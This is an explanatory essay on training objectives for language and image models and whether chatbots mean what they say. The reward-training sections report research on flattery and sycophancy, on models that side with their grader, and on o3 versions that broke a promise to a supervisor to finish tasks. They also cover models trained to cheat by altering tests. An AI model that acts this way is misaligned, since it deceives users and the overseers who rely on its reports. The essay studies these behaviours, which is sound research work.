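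| a | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.897 |
| Barcelona | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.996 |

Weighting each loss by how often the token occurs gives an average of 0.434 nats. A model that matched the data exactly would still have a loss of 0.392 nats, the entropy of the data, because nobody can tell from these five words which continuation a given writer chose. Training can remove only the remaining 0.042 nats, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's.

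The proof that no other model does better is short. Write *p* for the data's probabilities and *q* for the model's. The loss is −Σ *p* ln *q* and the entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, so the difference between them is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). For any positive number *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, and the two are equal only when *x* is 1. Putting *q*/*p* in place of *x* gives

Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*) ≤ Σ *p* (*q*/*p* − 1) = Σ *q* − Σ *p* = 1 − 1 = 0.

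Reversing the sign shows that the difference is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every token. The same holds for whole documents. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that the loss per token times document length equals the entropy of the documents plus the divergence between the two distributions over documents.

So pretraining favours a match with the data, including the 4% of writers who put "Barcelona". A model that gave "Barcelona" zero probability would incur an infinite loss whenever the word turned up. Although the objective doesn't reward telling the truth, it may well reward having the truth available, because mistakes are not spread evenly over the world's text. "Barcelona" is rare after these words in encyclopedias and common in lists of things people get wrong about Spain. Keeping track of which city really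 is the capital, and separately of what kind of text this is, would help a model to predict both.

In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen open models on four sets of reasoning problems. As base models wrote out their reasoning and became more certain of an answer, the correct answer did not reliably become more probable. The link generally grew stronger with further training. They also prove that growing certainty does not by itself imply progress towards a correct answer. If a base model becomes surer of "Madrid" as it writes, whether its prediction has moved closer to the truth depends on the text it learned from.

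*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model in pretraining never encounters the consequences of its own outputs. The next word of the training text is the same whatever the model predicted, so the model has no incentive to work out what effect its words will have. Grice's conditions require an intention to affect an audience. Pretraining does not reward a model for having such an intention of its own, although inferring the aims of the people who wrote the text may help the model predict their words. This makes a communicative intention in a base model less likely but does not rule it out, because an ability can appear without being directly rewarded.

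### Choosing a token

The loss fixes a target for the probabilities but does not determine how a program should use them. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. The alternative is random sampling, as in the earlier example. Most commercial systems also adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Applied to the data figures above, this gives:

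| Next token | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 0.994 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| a | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Barcelona | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

At a temperature of 1, a model that matched the data would output "Barcelona" once in 25 tries. At 0.5 it would output it about once in 500 tries, and at 2 about once in seven. The network is the same in all three cases. Whoever runs the system picks the temperature, so the rate of false answers is a poor guide to what information the network contains.

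The best decoding method depends on the purpose. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that random sampling reproduces the true distribution of texts if the next-token probabilities are right, which suits someone who wants varied, natural writing. If someone wants the one correct answer, only deterministic methods can be optimal, and even these can go wrong. Suppose a model gives the one-word reply "Madrid" with probability 0.45 and starts with "It" with probability 0.55, followed by one of ten equally likely endings. Greedy decoding starts with "It" and produces a reply with probability 0.055, although "Madrid" had probability 0.45. This happens because the decoding program looks only one token ahead.

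### Whether the random draw counts against intent

A chatbot's last step is usually a random choice among likely next words, but the randomness is optional. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, the same network gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, barring small numerical differences in the hardware. A person who means something does not usually choose words at random, but if randomness were all that kept a chatbot from meaning what it says, a user could give it intentions by changing a setting, which is hard to believe.

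What the draw decides matters more. Someone who has decided to tell a tourist the capital of Spain could toss a coin between "Madrid" and "It's Madrid" and would mean the same thing either way. If the coin decided between "Madrid" and "Barcelona", the speaker's belief about Spain would no longer explain which city the tourist heard. On Davidson's account, that would be a good reason to deny that the speaker was intentionally informing the tourist. A chatbot's draw can select between wordings of the same answer, such as one that starts with "Madrid" and one that starts with "The", or between different answers, such as "Madrid" and "Barcelona".

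Researchers can measure how much the draw decides. G. and Lindsey computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position for Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The median was 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, about as uncertain as an even choice among five or six tokens, and 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies. With two candidate tokens, 0.02 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.997 for the likelier one, so the draw decides almost nothing at a typical position in a reply. The draw could still matter at a few positions without affecting the median, and one of them could be where the reply names a city. The objection has some force, but almost entirely at those positions.

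### What a low loss implies about longer passages

A model that predicts one token at a time does not necessarily look only one token ahead, though people often assume it does. The example of "an" is evidence against that assumption, and Cao and Vempala's main theorem, from December 2025, supports a much stronger conclusion.

The theorem concerns checking programs, which Cao and Vempala call distinguishers. A distinguisher reads the beginning of a real document and the next *k* tokens, either from the same document or from the model, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 if a bracket never closes or if a calculation is wrong. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's text and for real text. If it flags 30% of the model's continuations and 10% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.2.

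Cao and Vempala prove that, for any passage length *k* and any tolerance ε, minimising the next-token loss yields a model against which no distinguisher up to a chosen size and running time has an advantage greater than ε. The model's size grows only polynomially with *k*, 1/ε and the size of the distinguishers, and doesn't depend on document length.

The proof uses a distinguisher to build a better model. If a distinguisher has an advantage of α, making the continuations it flags slightly less probable lowers the next-token loss by at least α²/4*k*, and the new model is only a little larger than the old one. So if moving to a slightly larger network lowers the best achievable loss by less than ε²/4*k*, no distinguisher of the chosen kind can have an advantage above ε. Applying this result doesn't require finding a distinguisher or knowing what it checks.

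One procedure is to pick a network size at random from a suitable range, minimise the loss, do the same for the next size up, and keep the smaller model if the loss hardly improves. The loss starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so it can drop sharply at only a limited number of sizes. Trying two sizes therefore succeeds with a probability of at least 0.9.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. It covers recurrent neural networks, which read a text in order and carry a memory forward, but not the newer transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network within the given limits, which ordinary training does not guarantee. For passages of 100 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, the improvement that matters is 0.000025 nats per token. Cao and Vempala do not work out how much training text this would take.

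The network's running time can also grow exponentially with the length of the passage. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text, and give the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A small program can check a proposed answer by multiplying, but no known method finds the factors of very large numbers efficiently.

The theorem is at best suggestive about how GPT or Claude came to write coherent essays, but it is a strong answer to the argument about looking one token ahead. If a model neglected how passages develop, some checker could tell its passages from real ones, and its next-token loss could still be lowered. The theorem doesn't show whether a network produces coherent passages by settling on later words in advance or in some other way, which is a question for experiments on planning inside models.

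In practice, training can also get stuck well short of the minimum. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple path-finding puzzle that earlier researchers designed to expose this problem. Several paths lead from a starting point, and the model must write down the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because the list of connections determines each later step.

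During training, the model always sees the correct earlier steps, so it learns to follow a path that has already been started and gets little practice at choosing one. With two, five and twenty paths, models trained in the ordinary way succeeded 50%, 20% and 5% of the time, as expected from picking a path at random. When Thankaraj and colleagues inserted a later part of the path before the first step in the training examples, success rose to 100% in all three cases, with no change to the network's design. A model with the lowest possible loss would also get the first step right, so the ordinary models failed because they did not reach that minimum. Their failure is therefore not evidence against conclusions about a model that does reach it.

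### A lookup table with the same outputs

Even a perfect match with the data would only establish which outputs a system produces and how often. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that this can't establish whether the system is intelligent. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent, because of how each processes information. Block didn't require machines to work as people do. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians who talked and traded with us unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours.

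Block's example, now usually known as Blockhead, is a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. The glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to a lookup in an enormous database. The machine could converse well about Spain without ever thinking about Spain.

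The example also applies to language models. A program could draw each token from a table that lists, for every possible text up to some length, the next-token probabilities a trained model would compute. It would have exactly the same distribution as the model. So would a third system that worked out what the user wanted to know, recalled the answer and chose words to convey it, provided it chose each token with the same probability as the model. All three would have exactly the same loss.

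A language model can't store a separate answer for every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering texts of only 20 tokens would need about 10⁹⁴ rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a real network has vastly fewer parameters than that. It could still rely on memorised phrases and shortcuts. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) treats whether a model uses table lookup or internal representations as a question about the algorithm it runs. He argues that lookup fails to explain some of what language models do, and that representations at least partly drive their behaviour. The evidence for that has to come from studying the trained model, since its loss would be the same whichever algorithm produced its probabilities.

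*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Whether a system has intentions depends on which of the earlier accounts one holds. Davidson and Bratman both require particular states inside the speaker, so they could credit the reasoning system with an intention to inform and deny one to the table. On Dennett's view, the two are much harder to separate, because treating either as a speaker who wants to inform would predict its answers equally well. Even on his view, having a next-token distribution isn't enough for a system to have intentions.

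That is true of people as well. If you asked a friend for the capital of Spain many times, wiping their memory after each reply, they would mostly say "Madrid", sometimes "Madrid, I think", and occasionally "Why do you ask?" The equation at the start of this section would split the frequencies of those replies into next-word probabilities, but nobody would conclude from this that the friend meant nothing. Inferring a lack of intention from such a description is an instance of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

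For the friend, the distribution is an outsider's summary, while a language model computes its distribution explicitly and the program then draws from it. This difference concerns only the last stage of the chatbot's processing. The computation that leads up to the probabilities could still be anything from a collection of shortcuts to something much more like the friend's reasoning.

### Traces of the objective

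The training objective does affect behaviour, though, and researchers can sometimes predict how. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that one should study a language model by asking what problem its training required it to solve. Biologists study animals the same way. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, have better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on buried food. Because language models learn to predict internet text, McCoy and colleagues predicted that the models would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

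"Embers of Autoregression" used eleven tasks to test whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are more accurate when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

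GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of a task. It translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare version. In one example, it correctly decoded a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, by far the most common shift on the internet. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

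That sentence is fluent but has little to do with the message. The evidence in this case suggests that GPT-4 wasn't reporting what the message said, since its answer seems to have been shaped more by what is likely in English than by the letters. People are sensitive to likelihood too. Someone taking down a message over a bad phone line also tends to hear sentences that make sense. Combining partial evidence with expectations is a reasonable way to guess, but GPT-4's case is odd because the task required no guessing.

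In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests a year later on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, although it used far more reasoning tokens for second letters. But it still did better on more probable answers and more common tasks. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When a list contained only words beginning with "i", it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

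Musawi and Lu (2025) found a similar effect in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. They gave GPT-4o 25 messages in ordinary English words and 25 in nonsense words, all encoded by shifting each letter three places in the alphabet. It decoded every English message but only 28% of the nonsense ones, though the letter-by-letter procedure is identical. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised how common words look in this cipher. A tendency to predict ordinary English would produce the same gap, and their test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

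In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (November 2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters with no underlying message and asked which shift had produced them. No shift was more plausible than any other, yet each model had its own stable preferences.

Such traces can disappear almost completely. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 could count 30 letters but miscounted 29, a number that occurs less often in text. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six recent models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without written reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a lot of it. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way. There is still a gap on harder material. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports an average accuracy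 of 0.96 on standard probability exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones, many of which need no more advanced mathematics than the standard ones. Familiar wording may explain part of this gap, but counterintuitive problems are hard for people too.

The question about Spain is a poor test for such traces because "Madrid" is both the true answer and the most likely text. A system that tracked only likelihood would give the same reply as one that tracked the facts. The shift cipher is more informative because an experimenter can choose a message that is improbable as English but has exactly one correct decoding. A system that decodes such messages as reliably as ordinary ones must be responding to the letters, whatever its training rewarded.

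## What changes when a model is trained on rewards

After pretraining, a model that matched its data perfectly would answer "Barcelona" as often as the people who wrote the data did. Engineers want better answers than that, so they use reward training, which scores each answer as a whole.

### Where the reward comes from

When people supply the scores, training has two stages, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out before analysing the second. Engineers start by building an automatic judge. They collect pairs of replies to the same request, ask a paid rater which is better, and train another network, the reward model, to predict the rater's choice. The reward model takes in a text and puts out a single number, the reward. In the usual version, the gap between two rewards gives the predicted chance that a rater will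 prefer reply *A* to reply *B*:

*P*(*A* preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*)))

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them, and a reply that scores two points higher should win 88%.

In the next stage, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights so that higher-scoring replies become more probable. Nobody has to read these replies, so engineers can repeat the step as often as their computing power allows.

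The reward only roughly measures what people want. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which raters agreed with one another on 68% and 72% of comparisons, and they note that most projects recruited raters only in the United States, or there and in Southeast Asia. Stone and Stojnić describe research showing that raters, and reward models fitted to their choices, often prefer a reply that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints the user. Chatbots trained this way praise work more warmly when the user is invested in it, and often give up correct answers when challenged. In the exchange with Amanda Guinzburg, ChatGPT called one of the essays it had never retrieved "a stunning piece". High rewards for flattery would be enough to produce this behavior, even if nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

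In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace raters. It checks whether the final answer is right, or whether the code passes its tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the program ignores how that reasoning is worded. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that such training lets the wording drift without limit from ordinary language, while training on example texts does not. In the experiments, drift arose on new kinds of reasoning task, where the base model could not already produce the rewarded behaviour. Reasoning that has drifted into apparent nonsense is unlikely to be addressed to a reader, even if it leads to a useful answer.

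### The formula

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak poem and asks for an opinion. The chatbot gives a blunt reply with probability 0.6, a flattering one with 0.3 and some other reply with 0.1. The flattering reply gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If training only maximised reward, the optimal model would flatter every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. In practice it produces repetitive and less fluent text, and they argue that it would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because nobody wants a model that can produce only one text.

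The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write *p* for the starting model's probabilities, *q* for the trained model's and *r* for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

*J*(*q*) = Σ *q r* − β Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time measuring how far the trained model has moved from the starting one, and the number β sets how much that movement costs. The best *q* is

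*q*\*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to one. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). With β = 0.5, the poem example comes out like this:

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Flattering | 0.3 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.76 |
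| Other | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

To see why this is the best possible *q*, rearrange the solution to get *r* = β ln(*q*\*/*p*) + β ln *Z*, and put that into the objective. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

*J*(*q*) = β ln *Z* − β Σ *q* ln(*q*/*q*\*)

The remaining sum is a divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *q*\*. In the example, the solution scores 0.54 on the objective, while leaving the model unchanged would score 0.30. Flattering every time would score 0.40, because the penalty would cancel most of the extra reward.

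The blunt reply is still six times as probable as the "other" reply, since neither received any reward. A reply that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however large its reward. The result also depends strongly on β. The flattering reply's final probability is 0.41 if β is 2, and above 0.999 if β is 0.1.

The same arithmetic can make correct answers more likely. If a model wrongly answers "Barcelona" 4% of the time and "Madrid" otherwise, and a checker gives a reward of 1 only for "Madrid", training with β = 0.5 lowers the probability of the wrong answer to about 0.6%.

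Real training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. For the same amount of drift, the penalty can produce a higher measured reward, but no more of what the reward was supposed to measure. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites earlier findings that if training goes on too long, the reward can keep rising while the replies stop improving or get worse.

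### Rewarding words and rewarding beliefs

The reward enters the formula only as a number. Two different scorers could produce that number for the replies about the poem. One gives 1 to any reply containing the word "brilliant", and the other gives 1 to a reply if the poet believes the poem is good after reading it. If only the flattering reply contains the word and only that reply produces the belief, both scorers give 1, 0 and 0, and the trained model flatters with probability 0.76 in either case.

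So we can't tell from the shift towards flattery whether training rewarded a word or someone's state of mind, and we can tell even less about whether the model now aims at either.

The two scorers rate replies differently once the readers vary. A poet who distrusts gushing praise might believe a measured compliment and dismiss "brilliant". Over many such readers, the scorer that checks beliefs would favour replies fitted to the person, so a model could score higher by keeping track of what each reader already thinks. The word-counting scorer would never favour replies for being fitted in this way. Training on the effects of words can therefore push a model to represent its audience, provided that those effects differ between readers in ways the model can pick up from the conversation.

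### A revised prediction or an agent

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, which starts with a probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility fits new evidence, and rescales the results. Here the starting model supplies the initial probabilities, and exp(*r*/β) represents how well each reply fits the evidence. On this reading, the trained chatbot is still a kind of predictor, one that gives the probability of each reply on the assumption that the reply scores well.

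Filtering the old model's replies gives the same distribution without any training. If the old model answers the poet and we keep every flattering reply, but keep each of the others with probability exp(−2), or about 0.135, then 76% of the remaining replies are flattering. Korbak and colleagues mention filtering as a simple relative of reward training. Filtering leaves the network unchanged, so the network can't have acquired a wish to please anyone. A network with retrained weights might have acquired one, but its output probabilities would be the same.

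The traditional vocabulary of reinforcement learning instead suggests that the model is an agent, that its replies are actions, and that it has learned to act to bring about certain outcomes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis about what such training produces, because seeking reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends.

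These readings explain the flattering reply differently. If the chatbot is a revised predictor, it writes what a flatterer would write, and any wish to please belongs to the speaker that the text portrays. If it is an agent, it may praise the poem because praise gets it something. Pleasing the poet would then be a means to an end, which is much closer to an intention.

Korbak and colleagues argue for the Bayesian picture because maximising reward without the penalty ruins the text, while methods that aim at a target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results. The picture seems to explain why the text stays fluent, but it doesn't establish what goes on inside the network, since a system that pursued outcomes could produce the same target distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole sequences of steps, so a program that works for hours also has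 a Bayesian description, and long tasks don't by themselves show what goes on inside the network either.

The two pictures differ more in what they lead us to expect when circumstances change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that conspicuous features of the environment drive what the agents go on to pursue. So even when a system is plainly an agent, we can't infer its goal from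 its reward.

### Stone and Stojnić's case against communicative intentions

Stone and Stojnić think that reward training gives strong reasons to deny that chatbots have communicative intentions. They argue that chatbots make decisions in the wrong way, have the wrong goals, and respond too little to their audience.

Their point about decisions starts from Bratman's idea that an intention is a commitment. They say that chatbots use reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into approximately optimal choices, and that it is unclear whether this involves commitment to any particular outcome.

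That describes the training better than it describes the chatbot. When a user asks about Spain, ordinarily no reward model is running and nothing is being maximised. A network with fixed weights computes probabilities, and how it does so is an open question. People are usually thought to need commitments because they have limited time to think, and a network has limited computation for each token. Training could well favour a network that settles on an answer and sticks to it. On this point, Stone and Stojnić say only that chatbots "may well lack" the relevant states, and their argument supports nothing stronger.

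On goals, they argue that a speaker has to aim at expressing a particular proposition, while a reward model scores particular texts and need not consistently score texts that convey one proposition higher than texts that convey another. They imagine a sycophantic system whose user asks which of two claims is right and adds a guess. The system says "Yes" whatever the guess was, and then gives the right answer. If the user asks, "Is it Madrid or Barcelona? I think it's Barcelona," the system answers, "Yes, it's Madrid."

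It's a good example of a word that is rewarded regardless of its meaning. But the rest of the reply still follows the facts. Part of an answer can come from a preference for certain words, while another part may come from something more like an aim to give the right city. How much of this there is depends on the reward. A checker that accepts "Madrid", "It's Madrid" and "The capital is Madrid", and rejects every way of saying "Barcelona", consistently favours one proposition. But it rewards a correct written answer whether or not anyone ever reads it.

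The argument about the audience is harder to answer. A reward model tracks the combined preferences of paid raters, who are not the person now asking about Spain. The raters liked replies for several reasons, and being informed was only one of them. Grice's conditions also require a speaker to intend that the listener respond partly because the listener recognises the speaker's intention. Stone and Stojnić ask what this requirement could even mean as a constraint on a reward for text.

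Combined preferences can still include a preference for replies that suit the individual. Raters who see that a user already knows the capital will presumably give a lower rating to a reply that repeats it. Flattery also requires some sensitivity to what the user hopes to hear, although, as Stone and Stojnić say, shallow cues in the text might be enough for that. So ordinary reward training encourages some responsiveness to the user, mostly as a way to get approval, but does little to directly encourage anything as specific as Grice's third condition. This makes a communicative intention less likely than if training had rewarded one, but still possible, because the reward doesn't determine what the model learns, as the coin example showed.

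### Long tasks

Stone and Stojnić briefly consider systems that add instructions, retrieved documents or step-by-step reasoning. They say these additions only make it harder to attribute communicative intentions to the system, because the basis for its choices becomes less transparent and the same reward model still guides those choices.

Less transparency makes an intention harder to find, but that doesn't mean the intention is less likely to exist. The claim about the reward model also doesn't fit systems that learn from automatic checks on long tasks. For example, a model repairing a hotel's booking software reads files, edits them, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours, and earns a reward only if the software works at the end. Each error message depends on what the model just wrote, whereas in pretraining the next word was the same whatever the model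 predicted.

Under these conditions, the objections about decisions and goals are much weaker. A system that reconsidered the software's design at every step would seldom finish, so we have reason to expect training to favour something like commitment to a design. Thousands of different texts earn the same reward if the software works, so the reward no longer depends on particular wording.

The objection about the audience mostly still holds, because software has no beliefs. A system that learned only by editing files and running tests would never have been rewarded for changing anybody's mind. But if a task can't succeed until a hotel clerk supplies a missing date, the system has to ask, and the clerk will answer only after recognising that the question is meant to get the date. Success then depends on that recognition, which is very nearly Grice's third condition. Whether a chatbot's training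 encouraged communicative intentions may therefore depend on how often its tasks included people, or simulated people, whose understanding affected the result.

### Models that side with their grader

A system trained on rewards does have one audience that always matters to its score, which is its grader. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can get high rewards without doing this, just as the chatbot that flattered poems could have picked up a habit of praise without representing its raters.

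A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believe about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, which said that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of programming while users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

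The conflict between grader and users is essential to the design. In earlier trials with only one set of preferences, models seemed to infer that if one party liked a style, the others would too. A model that adopted the grader's style might then just have been trying to please users. With the two in conflict, the measure is how often the first copy uses a style minus how often the second copy does:

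gap = rate(grader rewards it, users oppose it) − rate(grader opposes it, users prefer it)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues measured this at four points during the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Their documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law on three harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

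In one test of honesty, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the job only by using it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
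|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, made it keep its promise.

Redwood Research had separately trained two more models, which learned to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. On one matter of style, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

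This is better evidence of something like an intention than any fact about the training objective. On Davidson's account, a belief and a desire together cause an intentional action. Researchers changed what looks like a belief, and the behaviour changed as it would if the model wanted the grader's approval. They did not find or change the desire separately. The model made its promise to the supervisor, not the grader, and the researchers did not vary what it believed about the supervisor. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the promise was meant to make the supervisor believe anything. Telling the model that the supervisor never reads its messages would be one way to test that.

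The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the beliefs it targeted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its training on checked answers and did not replicate the effect. This result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents needed more work. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every model trained on checked answers ends up like o3.

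### Which habits spread

The formula partly explains why training might make a model more attentive to its grader. Any trait becomes more common if replies that have it earn a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than replies in general. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure, since following the grader's preferences scores well in many different environments, as Højmark and colleagues note.

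Some made-up numbers show how variety could favour a general strategy of this kind. Suppose a model has a separate trick for each kind of task, with a starting weight of 0.1, and a general habit of working out what the grader checks, with a starting weight of 0.001. Each rewarded use multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1. If the model trains on 100 tasks of one kind and both strategies are rewarded every time, the trick stays a hundred times as strong as the habit. With ten tasks of each of ten kinds, each trick is rewarded only ten times and grows to 0.26, while the habit is rewarded a hundred times and grows to nearly 14. *Physics of RL*, an earlier piece built on a toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start.

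Like reward-seeking, doing what the user asked earns a reward on every kind of task, as long as the grader scores it correctly, so variety in the tasks by itself favours both strategies. They earn different rewards only when the grader makes mistakes, and then the reward goes to the model that follows the grader.

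## How image generators are trained, and whose expression an image is

Most image generators learn to remove noise from pictures, so the argument that a system "only predicts the next word" doesn't apply to them. The question about intent remains, because a picture of a cat reading a newspaper has to show the cat in some colour, and the person who asked for the picture may not have chosen it.

### Learning to remove noise

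A digital picture is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel on a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white. To make a training example, a program takes a picture *x*₀ from the collection, draws a random number ε for every pixel from a bell curve centred on zero, and adds these numbers at a strength σ:

*x* = *x*₀ + σε

The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and usually a caption, and outputs a prediction ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the average squared error over pixels, pictures and noise levels:

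loss = average of (ε − ε̂)²

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.3, the random number is 0.8 and σ is 0.5. The noisy pixel is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. If the network predicts 0.6 for the random number, the squared error is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Subtracting the predicted noise from the noisy pixel gives an estimate of the original, 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, so predicting the noise and estimating the original pixel are the same task.

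When a picture is very noisy, many different originals could have produced it. The average squared error of a guess at the original equals the variance of those possible originals plus the squared distance between the guess and their mean. Training can reduce only the distance, so the best guess is the mean. But the mean of thousands of photographs is a blur, so a generator ordinarily can't get from pure noise to a good picture in one step. It removes some of the noise and guesses again from the slightly cleaner picture, which fewer originals could have produced. It repeats this many times.

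Many systems also scale the picture down as they add noise, or work on a compressed version of it. That changes the formulas a little but not the argument.

### A training set of two numbers

The smallest useful case is a "picture" with one pixel and a training set of two examples, −1 and +1, equally common. Given a noisy value *x*, the bell curve makes the probability that the original was +1 equal to

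*P*(+1 | *x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*x*/σ²))

The best guess is the average of +1 and −1 weighted by their probabilities. This equals tanh(*x*/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1.

At *x* = 0.5 and σ = 1, the original was +1 with probability 0.73 and −1 with probability 0.27, so the best guess is 0.46. If σ is only 0.5, the same *x* is much stronger evidence for +1, so the probability of +1 rises to 0.98 and the best guess to 0.96.

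The program generates a value by alternating between making a guess and removing noise. Each time it halves the noise level, it moves the current value halfway towards the guess, and at the last step it moves the value all the way.

| Noise level σ | Current value | Best guess | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

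With enough steps, every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. The output is always one of the two training examples, and the random start determines which.

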